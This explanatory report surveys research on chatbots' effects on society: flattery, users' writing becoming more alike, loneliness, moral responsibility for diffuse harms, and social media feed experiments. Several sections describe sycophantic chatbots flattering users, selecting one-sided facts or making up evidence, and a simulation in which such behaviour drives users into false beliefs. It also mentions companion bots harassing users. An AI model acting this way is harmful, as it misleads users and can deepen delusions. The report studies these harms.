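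On public knowledge, people who explored crime rates or vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as people who searched the web. Against material written by experts, the results were mixed. (Most of these studies used versions of ChatGPT that are now old.)

The effect of using chatbots to persuade voters depends on how a campaign would otherwise have tried to reach them. Chatbots persuade people much better than no message and somewhat better than a written one, but it is unclear whether they persuade better than a video advertisement. Tappin adds that far more people will sit through a 30-second ad than will discuss politics with a campaign's chatbot for five or ten minutes, so the ad could change more votes even if the chatbot were more convincing.

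The overall effect is therefore an average that depends on what users would otherwise have done. Suppose that an evening with a friend relieves loneliness by 3 points, an evening with a chatbot by 2, and an evening of videos not at all. If eight in ten users would otherwise have watched videos and two would have seen a friend, chatbots reduce loneliness by 1.4 points on average. If those proportions are reversed, chatbots increase it by 0.4 points.

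#### When everyone has a chatbot

Tappin also points out that this approach is limited because widespread adoption can change the alternatives themselves. For example, a friend you would otherwise have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

A trial that takes a product away from a few users can make a harmful product look helpful. Suppose that an evening with friends relieves loneliness by 3 points, an evening with a chatbot by 2, and an evening of watching videos by 0. Everyone used to spend evenings with friends but now spends them with a chatbot. When a researcher takes the chatbot away from a few people, their friends are still busy with chatbots, so they watch videos. The trial correctly finds that the chatbot relieves each participant's loneliness by 2 points, but even with the chatbot, everyone is 1 point worse off than before chatbots arrived.

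Some evidence supports the early steps of such a process. In an experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people each discuss a problem with a chatbot and then think about raising it with someone close to them. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Both effects were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than a partner. If people act on these feelings, their friends will have fewer conversations too, even friends who don't use AI. But in the same researchers' three-week trial, people spent just as much time with others, so the evidence so far shows a change in expectations but not in behaviour.

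### Do people who use the same models become more alike?

Effects on users' writing mostly do add up to an effect on society. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies that measured this. People's essays were less varied when they wrote with a chatbot than when they wrote alone. Access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar. In a brainstorming test, each person felt more productive, but the group's ideas converged. An analysis of 880,000 texts found that the writing had become more uniform and less complex, while its core content had stayed the same.

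Chatbots can also change what a text argues. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave a chatbot to 55 of them, chosen at random. Among people who had it generate much of their text, essays that took neither side were nearly 70% more common. But participants chose how much to use it, so people with no strong opinion may have been more likely to let it write for them.

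The same researchers avoided that problem in a further test. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and all moved the essays in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked to correct the grammar changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

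Some of these effects reach people who never asked a chatbot for anything. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis which found that AI had written or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Those reviews gave scores a full point higher on average, and put less weight on whether a paper was clear or significant. If each paper gets four reviews and the AI-written ones fall at random, 39% of papers will have none, and their authors will compete at a disadvantage against papers with more generous reviewers. (Reviewers who use chatbots may be more lenient anyway, so the full point isn't necessarily the chatbots' doing.)

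#### Same words, different ideas

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, warns against treating similar wording as proof of similar thinking. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of these programs need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% in May 2026.

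Burtch then compared the submissions' literal text and their approaches to the problem. The text became more alike after ChatGPT's release, including among contestants who had competed before it, but the variety of approaches didn't measurably shrink.

Burtch's explanation is that people make the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. A Kaggle contestant picks the algorithm but lets the assistant name the variables, so the variable names become more alike. On this view, how far people's ideas converge depends on how much of their thinking they delegate. Contestants have an unusually strong reason to make the important decisions themselves, because they win by being different, but someone writing a condolence letter may have no such reason.

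Even a harmless suggestion can create a risk when everybody accepts it. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five turn down only one good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, all five turn down one in ten. Each company's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would not reveal the difference.

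### Do flattering chatbots make opinions more extreme?

Chatbots that agree with everyone could drive people apart by making each person surer of what they already thought. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this can happen, from three experiments with 3,285 people. Short political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and validation made people enjoy the conversations. People also regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

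Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided, either at once or after talking to a chatbot for a few minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary one or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

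The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the gap to widen. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it compared with no chatbot.

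Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still pick up useful information. When a decision had a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less, and a comparison with 102 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy. These last two findings are somewhat reassuring about where competition is leading, but the tasks were mostly impersonal, and people probably want more flattery about a divorce than about a tax calculation.

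The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, only the deliberately sycophantic or disagreeable models affected political attitudes, while standard models did not. So a company could build a chatbot that polarises its users, but there is little evidence that ordinary chatbots are doing so. If anything, the decision experiment fits better with the findings that people's writing becomes more alike. Such convergence is welcome when people arrive at a correct answer, but harder to judge when the question is how much to give to a stranger.

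Flattery may do more damage when people have to discover something for themselves. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle about working out a hidden rule. Most people test only examples that fit their first guess. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the study as evidence that using AI may strengthen this habit.

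### How flattery could mislead a perfect reasoner

These results all come from real people or real texts. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead used a computer simulation to test whether someone has to reason badly to be drawn into a false belief.

The simulated user wants to know whether some claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. She starts at 50%. Each round of conversation then goes as follows:

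1. She states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her current belief. At 70% confidence, she says "safe" seven times in ten.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if it has to.
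4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a probability.

If she assumes that the chatbot is impartial, each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). The researchers call a spiral "catastrophic" when she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood, which takes 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones.

A user talking to an impartial chatbot almost never spirals within 100 rounds, but with a chatbot that is always sycophantic, she spirals half the time. She happens to voice a doubt, gets support for it, becomes a little more doubtful, and is then more likely to voice doubt again, though the chatbot isn't trying to convince her of anything. Even a chatbot that is sycophantic in one reply out of ten produces significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

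Banning the chatbot from making things up reduces the number of spirals but doesn't end them, because it can still choose which facts to mention. Each piece of evidence has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so with two to choose from, the chatbot has at least one misleading fact in 64% of rounds. Warning the user also helps. A user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her, and works out how much, is much safer, particularly when the flattery is extreme and so easier to detect. She is still at some risk from moderate flattery, and a chatbot that sticks to facts is more dangerous to her than one that makes things up, apparently because its flattery is harder to detect.

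The simulation is good evidence that spirals don't require stupidity or mental illness, but it can't show how common they are. The simulated user has no friends, no search engine and no memory of having been wrong before, and the researchers chose the strength of the evidence more or less arbitrarily. One real case follows the pattern quite closely. Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. He suspected at some point that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

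The result is also compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which chatbots brought people's decisions closer together, because that experiment measured averages after about three minutes of conversation. If one user in a thousand spirals after weeks of talking, an hour-long study of 1,500 people will not detect it, and the other 999 may well be better informed than before.

### How could anyone measure an effect on society?

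Several methods could do better than short trials, but each needs data that a different party holds.

| Method | What it compares | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run holdout | Users with a new design and a random group kept off it for months | The company | Users can switch to a rival |
| Staggered rollout | Places that get a feature early or late | The company has dates and usage; public bodies have health and work records | Places may differ in other ways |
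| Paid abstention | People paid to stop and people who carry on | Researchers, plus usage logs from participants | The most attached users refuse |
| Time diaries | How people spend their days as their chatbot use changes | Researchers and statistics offices | No random assignment |
| Linked records | Adopters and non-adopters | Governments | Covers only what governments record |

A long-run holdout, such as leaving a random group on the older model for three months, is the cheapest of these for a company to run. One with hundreds of millions of users can easily find 39,000 per group, even if most people ignore its surveys. The comparison weakens if people in the holdout use a rival's equivalent product instead. If half of them do, the measured difference halves, and the company needs four times as many people to detect it. There is also an ethical objection to withholding something that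 may be good for people, although companies routinely withhold features in A/B tests.

Holdouts, like most trials, miss effects on non-users. If a woman in the test group stops calling her brother, who is in the holdout, both become lonelier and the difference between the groups shrinks. A staggered rollout can capture these effects because it compares whole places. Suppose OpenAI gave a new memory feature to a random half of a country's towns in March and to the rest in September. Over the summer, researchers could compare everyone in the two groups of towns, including people who had never opened ChatGPT.

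This takes many more participants, because people in the same town resemble one another. Statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people surveyed per town and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between towns. With 1,000 people per town and a *ρ* of 0.01, the required sample rises from 1,570 people per group to about 17,000, spread over 17 towns. A study of that size could use a national health survey, but only if the company randomised the launch and published the dates.

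Outsiders can run the other methods without a company's permission. Zhao and colleagues' abstention trial, for example, needed a browser extension and money for the participants. Time diaries address Tappin's question most directly, because they record what people stop doing, online or offline, when they start talking to a chatbot. Usage logs can't capture the offline changes. The Danish study shows that a government can learn a lot about pay and hours by linking a survey to records it already keeps, but no government register records whether people feel close to their friends.

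All of these methods become harder to use as adoption spreads. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because people would differ only in their susceptibility. Researchers can still find adults who don't use chatbots and towns where few people use them.

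## Who is morally responsible when a harm is spread over many decisions?

The company that designs and releases the chatbot bears most of the responsibility, because it knows the most about the effects, can change the product and profits from it. Its staff, its investors, governments and sometimes users share the rest, to different degrees. Philosophers agree less on why a very small contribution to a harm is wrong, and on what people only distantly connected to the harm owe.

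Take an invented case. A product team tests a slightly more flattering version of its chatbot, finds that 61% of users return the next week instead of 60%, and releases it to everyone. Suppose that the update makes users very slightly lonelier on average and contributes to several hundred mental health crises that would not otherwise have happened. (The trials have not established that an ordinary update does this. The case assumes it, to see who would have to answer for it.)

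### Many hands

Dozens of people contributed to the update. A researcher chose the example answers, an engineer set the weight on users' approval, an analyst ran the A/B test, a manager approved the launch, and an executive had set a target for daily users. None of them wanted to make anyone lonelier. Dennis Thompson (1980) described this "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

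One could simply blame the person at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, objects that blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, whatever each of them did. He has nothing against fining a company, but he also wants to judge individuals, by two tests:

1. The person's action, or failure to act, was one of the causes of the outcome.
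2. The person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

The manager might say that someone else would have approved the update anyway. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for the manager, it also works for the substitute, and then no one is responsible. So he still counts the manager's approval as a cause if the launch would have needed it had no one else been willing to give it.

Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive who didn't foresee a particular mistake is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Someone who rewards teams for raising daily use should expect some of them to take shortcuts.

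By these tests, several people are partly responsible, each for something different. Braham and van Hees call this fragmented responsibility and distinguish it from a "void", where none of the people involved is responsible for the outcome. But several hundred crises still seem worse than a handful of modest faults added together, and Thompson accepts that such a mismatch can occur. He proposes naming people in advance who must watch how the organisation makes decisions, and who take the blame if they leave a known flaw in place. They need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because inside knowledge often comes from friends in the company. At a chatbot company, they could be a small group that sees all the A/B tests, can delay a launch and gets no bonus for growth.

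Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996 and added three more barriers to accountability. Developers call errors "bugs" that no one could have prevented. People blame the computer, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. And software companies own their products but use terms of service to deny liability for them. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends the argument to machine learning, where developers can also present errors as a natural result of statistics.

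Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as unavoidable changes as tools improve. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, so a company that launches a model today without one can hardly call its flattery an unforeseeable bug. It is less clear whom the company should answer to. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a company owes an account to everyone it exposed to a higher risk or only to those who were harmed. In the invented case no one can tell who was harmed, so an account owed only to those people would reach nobody.

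### What did the company know?

Former OpenAI researcher Gretchen Krueger said that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen," which directly challenges the excuse of ignorance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 she tested how OpenAI's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Her former colleague Steven Adler recalled Replika users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal tendencies.

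A more recent warning came in March 2025, weeks before the failed GPT-4o update, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Sam Altman asked a few senior staff to look into the emails. But the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. By Thompson's standard, not having looked is a poor excuse for someone who has been warned.

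Krueger was worried about vulnerable people who relied on a companion or got dangerous answers. Her statement is good evidence that OpenAI had notice of rare, grave harms, but weak evidence that it had notice of slight, widespread ones. It doesn't show that anyone foresaw a slight rise in loneliness among hundreds of millions of people, or that those who approved the 2025 update knew about a debate from 2020. For slight harms, a company mainly owes an effort to find out whether they occur, since only the company can easily run the experiment.

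*Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience*, a data scientist's blog post, points out that scientists needed decades to prove that second-hand smoke causes cancer, whereas staff can use an A/B test to measure a design's short-term effect within weeks, even for particular groups of users. The post estimates that if a change to ChatGPT raised the share of users with signs of psychosis or mania by a twentieth, it might affect the mental health of tens of thousands of people. This estimate assumes that users who show these signs have been harmed, which may not be true. Still, an analyst who could check for such effects and doesn't has less excuse than a tobacco worker had in 1950.

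### Can an effect be too small to matter?

The company could also say that hardly any user would notice a difference. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this is no excuse:

1. Each of 1,000 torturers turns a switch 1,000 times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Each torturer clearly acts wrongly.
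2. The torturers then change their method. Each presses a button that turns the switch once on all 1,000 machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.
3. If unnoticeable effects could never make an act wrong, none of these "harmless torturers" would be doing anything wrong.
4. That is absurd, so unnoticeable effects can make an act wrong.

Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. It may be because the tiny amounts of pain he causes 1,000 people add up to a great deal, or because he belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. To separate the two, Parfit imagines that only one torturer presses his button, and that the victims are already in severe pain from natural causes. If only the second explanation is correct, this man does nothing wrong. Parfit thought he does act wrongly, but knew that many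 people disagreed.

The flattering update is closer to the case of the single torturer, because most of a user's loneliness may come from a bereavement or a move to a new city, and the chatbot adds a little. Jeff McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, holds that adding to someone's agony is just as wrong whether the rest of it comes from other torturers or from insect bites. On this view, a small contribution can be wrong even when it isn't part of a group effort, so the company couldn't excuse itself by saying it wasn't acting together with anyone.

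But McMahan also thinks that it matters how pain is distributed, not just how much there is in total. He imagines 1,000 people who each give a barely noticeable shock to a different 1,000 victims, so that a million people each suffer one slight annoyance. The total is the same as in the torturers' case, but he considers each of these acts less wrong because no victim ends up in agony. The chatbot company therefore can't assess the wrong it does just by multiplying the average effect by the number of users. Making someone close to despair slightly lonelier adds to a great harm, while doing the same to a contented person is a small wrong, if it is one at all.

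Parfit applies similar reasoning to small chances. It would be wrong for nuclear engineers to ignore a one-in-a-million daily risk of disaster from each component, because many components running for many days would soon produce one. The same reasoning applies to an update that is very unlikely to harm any given user but reaches hundreds of millions of them.

But his arithmetic also counts small benefits, which torture doesn't have. If the same update makes the evenings of hundreds of millions of people slightly more pleasant, that counts too. So the company can still argue that the benefits outweigh the harm, but it can't dismiss the harm on the grounds that each person's share is tiny.

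### May adults choose flattery?

When OpenAI's staff argued about Replika in 2020, some said that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. This is a serious argument, because adults are free to read romances, drink wine and keep friends who never criticise them, and many would resent a company that decided they were too fragile for a warm chatbot.

How far the consent argument protects the company depends on what people chose. Someone who picks a "friendly" personality from a menu has made a choice, unlike someone whose default model changed overnight. People in the experiments on political conversations regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, so they could hardly have agreed to the flattery. Children can't consent in the way adults can, and a user's husband has no say. The argument therefore supports offering flattery as a clearly labelled option for adults more than adding it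 to everyone's default.

#### Novels, games and chatbots

People also choose fiction that may hurt them. After Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, suicides reportedly rose among young men, but few would call him responsible. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) treats talking to a chatbot as a similar game of make-believe. One woman discussed in the paper, who had turned ChatGPT into a boyfriend, said she didn't believe he was real, "but the effects that he has on my life are real".

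Voinea and colleagues hold creators responsible for harm that a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen and taken steps to prevent. They compare novels, games and chatbots on who controls the content, whether it changes, how actively people take part and whether the experience has natural stopping points. A novelist writes every word but can't watch people read or easily change the book after publication. Game developers leave more to the players, but they can monitor behaviour and release updates. A chatbot company has the least control over the story, because each user helps to write it. But it can monitor conversations and change the product for everyone at any time, as Replika did when its chatbots sexually harassed users. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the company bears more responsibility than the novelist, despite having less control over the words.

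They also argue that companies make the fiction "leaky". Unlike a novel, which ends, a chatbot is always available, remembers the user's life and appears in the same kind of window as messages from friends. Most users can probably still tell fiction from reality, but teenagers and some other vulnerable people may find it harder. If grave harms keep happening despite serious efforts to prevent them, withdrawing the product may be the responsible course.

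The comparison with novelists suits companion apps better than assistants. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether they were unfair to their sister wants a true answer and isn't playing make-believe. A flattering reply is closer to bad professional advice than to a gripping novel, so the defence that applies to novelists is even weaker here.

#### Does talk of user responsibility shift the blame?

In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) accuse companies of using the language of choice to shift responsibility onto users. Altman, for example, told the US Senate that OpenAI wanted to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". Character.AI reminds users that its characters aren't real people, and Replika warns that its AI isn't equipped to give advice. Maitra and colleagues ask why teenagers can freely use apps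 so misleading that they need such warnings. They accept that users bear some responsibility, but cite research on climate debates to argue that attention to individual behaviour crowds out political action.

The charge of blame-shifting is fair when a company uses a warning instead of a safer design. But Voinea and colleagues recommend disclaimers as one measure among many, because they remind users that the character is fictional. A disclaimer is not in itself evidence of blame-shifting, so we have to look at what else the company changed.

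### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, developed an account of responsibility for people who are connected to a harm but not to blame for it. Her example is clothing made in sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney alone had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, and each firm in the chain could point to pressure from the next. Her argument runs as follows:

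1. Some injustices result from many people and organisations pursuing ordinary goals within accepted rules.
2. It is usually impossible to trace which of their actions caused which part of the harm, so blaming individuals can't cover all of it.
3. Everyone who takes part still helps to keep the process going, and expects to be treated justly within it.
4. They therefore share a responsibility to make the process less unjust, which they can do only by acting together.

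Young doesn't want her account of responsibility to replace blame. A factory manager who has workers beaten is guilty, but punishing him doesn't release the retailers from their share of responsibility. Her account is mainly about the future, and she uses it to question practices that everyone regards as normal. One such practice in the chatbot industry is choosing between models by how many people come back.

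Young's model only partly fits the flattering update. She uses "structural injustice" to mean that whole categories of people face domination or lose the means to develop their abilities, and a slight rise in loneliness may not be that serious. An identifiable company also made an identifiable decision, so ordinary blame works better here than it does for sweatshops. Young's account is more useful for people less directly involved, such as investors, and for habits the whole industry shares.

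She holds that people with more power over a process bear more responsibility for changing it, and in later work she also considered privilege, interest and the ability to act collectively. The table lists similar questions about the flattering update.

| Who | Knowledge of the harm | Control | Benefit | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Most, from tests and conversations | Design and release | Revenue and growth | Test for longer, delay or withdraw the update |
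| Its staff | Varies with the job | Part of the process | Pay, often shares | Object, refuse or resign |
| Investors | Usage figures, but little on users' lives | Indirect, through money and board seats | Potentially very large | Ask for evidence on users' well-being |
| Businesses that build on the model | Their own users, but not the training | Choice of model, instructions and audience | Revenue | Test the model for their purpose, or switch |
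| App stores | Reviews and complaints | Which apps they list, and for what ages | Commission | Set conditions for listing |
| Users | Their own experience | Their own use | Help, company and enjoyment | Change settings, leave or complain together |
| Parents | Part of what their child does | Some, less with older teenagers | Little | Set limits and talk about use |
| Governments | Little, unless companies report it | Rules for the whole market | Jobs and tax revenue | Require disclosure and set common rules |

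Investors know little about individual updates, but they influence what companies aim for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe OpenAI as under enormous pressure to justify a $500 billion valuation. An investor who asks only about growth helps set the target that the product team then meets.

Businesses that build on a model share responsibility with its supplier. Cooper and colleagues note that models made for general use can cause harm in particular settings, and that the supplier may be partly to blame if it didn't say clearly what the model was for. Suppliers can also restrict how their models are used. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its technology for adult content.

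Users know least about a product's overall effect and can change only their own use, so they deserve little blame for that effect. But Young would still give them a part in putting things right. She says sweatshop workers share responsibility for fighting their working conditions because they know most about those conditions and have the strongest interest in changing them. Users who compare experiences and jointly press a company for changes would be doing something similar.

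### If rivals would do it anyway

A company may say that if it makes its chatbot less flattering, its users will move to a rival. OpenAI's "Code Orange" is evidence that this competitive pressure exists. The argument has some moral force, because a careful company can't protect anyone if it has no users. Young's factory owners make a similar argument about wages, and those close to bankruptcy may be right.

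Thompson warns against taking "I had no choice" literally. People who say it usually had options but disliked them all, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. A subcontractor facing bankruptcy has very few options, but a company that wants 5% more daily users could, for example, test an update for three months or offer a flattering style only to adults who ask for it.

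Even where the competition defence succeeds, it commits the company to something:

1. The company says that it would reduce flattery if its rivals did too.
2. A rule that binds all of them would remove the penalty for going first.
3. If the company means what it says, it therefore has a moral reason to support such a rule, and fear of losing users is no longer a reason to oppose it.

Young says a typical argument for labour standards is that they let decent employers treat workers well without being undersold. Parfit describes fishermen on a lake who each gain by catching more, until the stock collapses and none of them can feed their children. A limit on everyone's catch would benefit them all.

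Chatbot companies are in a different position, because the harm falls mainly on their users. If flattery makes people use chatbots more, every company may profit from it, and none has a selfish reason to want it limited. Their duty to support common rules must therefore rest on concern for users, and the public has less reason to expect them to fulfil it unprompted.

The duty doesn't extend to every proposal. A company could reasonably oppose a rule that banned all warmth, or one that only the largest firms could afford to follow, but it should then suggest a better one. A company that lobbies against any limit on its competitors can no longer use competition as an excuse for its own design.

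## What did research on social media settle?

Research on social media settled two modest points. Ranking posts by how much people react to them changes what people see, and adults who give up Facebook for a few weeks feel slightly better on average. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to depression among teenagers, and there is little evidence that the ranking itself makes people unhappy. One of the best-known studies of harm covers an early version of Facebook that had no ranked feed.

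### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the site's news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends, over videos and articles that people consume passively. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

To rank posts, a feed like Facebook's predicts how likely a user is to react to each one, and in what way. Each kind of reaction has a weight, and the posts with the highest totals go to the top:

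score = sum of (chance of each reaction × its weight)

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Facebook's internal points system counted a like as one point, an emoji reaction as five and a substantial comment as 30. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo scores (0.20 × 1) + (0.01 × 30) = 0.5. The same user has a 5% chance of liking an angry post about immigration and a 4% chance of writing a substantial comment, so that post scores (0.05 × 1) + (0.04 × 30) = 1.25. The post ranks higher, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo.

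In September 2021, the Journal began publishing reports based on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Researchers at the company had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage, and political parties in Europe had told Facebook that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people. Staff proposed fixes, but according to an internal memo from 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to apply one of them widely if it would noticeably reduce interactions. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan hostility in the US had been growing for decades before the company existed.

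The documents are good evidence of what employees believed and what the company weighed against their warnings, but weaker evidence of how the ranking affected users. Establishing those effects requires experiments.

### What people react to and what they want

Twitter, now called X, also ranked posts by predicted reactions. In 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they wanted. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

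The tweets picked by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than those users would have seen otherwise, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about that side. Users liked the algorithm's picks slightly better overall, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets they would have seen otherwise, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet in Twitter's own A/B tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site. A rise in engagement therefore doesn't prove that people wanted everything the algorithm added.

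Asking users what they want would fix only part of this. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, mainly because the new ranking dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People can sincerely prefer what is bad for public debate, much as most participants in one chatbot trial chose the flattering version.

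### Do feeds change people's politics?

The largest test of a feed's effects took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed a random group of users the newest posts first for three months. These users spent less time on the sites but were no less polarised at the end than users who kept the algorithm. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a companion experiment on Facebook that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

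Meta, which owns both sites, worked on these studies with outside academics. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) makes a more specific criticism of the comparison group. Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment, mostly to limit false claims of election fraud. In the paper's data, the untrustworthy share of the news that users viewed fell by about 24% around that time. So for part of the experiment, Guess and colleagues were comparing the newest-first feed with an algorithm that Meta had temporarily changed to limit misinformation.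 The usual algorithm might have looked worse, though nobody knows whether using it would have changed the result on polarisation.

Switching an algorithm off is also different from never having had one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on policies and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations. Among people who already had the algorithm, switching it off did not change these views.

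The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following those accounts after it was turned off. This may be why the Meta experiment found no effect, since it also removed an algorithm that people had used for years. However, only about a quarter of the participants had chosen the newest-first feed beforehand, and they may have been easier to influence than the rest. Neither switch measurably affected well-being or hostility between the parties.

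People's hostility towards the other party does change when researchers directly change the posts they see. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that re-ordered X users' feeds, using a language model to identify posts that expressed contempt for the other party or for democratic rules. Moving these posts down for a week made people about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and showing more of them made people about 2.5 degrees colder. The hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the researchers detected no such effect in the survey afterwards.

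*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people and up to six months of treatment. It tested five rankings, which promoted content such as reliable news and posts that both Democrats and Republicans would value. Hostility between the parties fell by an average of 0.03 standard deviations across the five rankings. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the sites. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so making a feed less divisive need not reduce its use by much.

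| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Feelings towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | 3 months | No clear change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | No clear change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | About 2 degrees warmer, or 2.5 colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |

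These experiments may understate ranking's effect on society, because they change the feeds of a few people while everyone else posts as before. If a platform stopped rewarding attacks, politicians might write fewer of them, and then even a newest-first feed would contain fewer. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which rankings that rewarded engagement and were tailored to each user increased audience polarisation and the consumption of extreme material. But a controlled setting leaves out most of the other influences on people's politics.

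### Does quitting make people happier?

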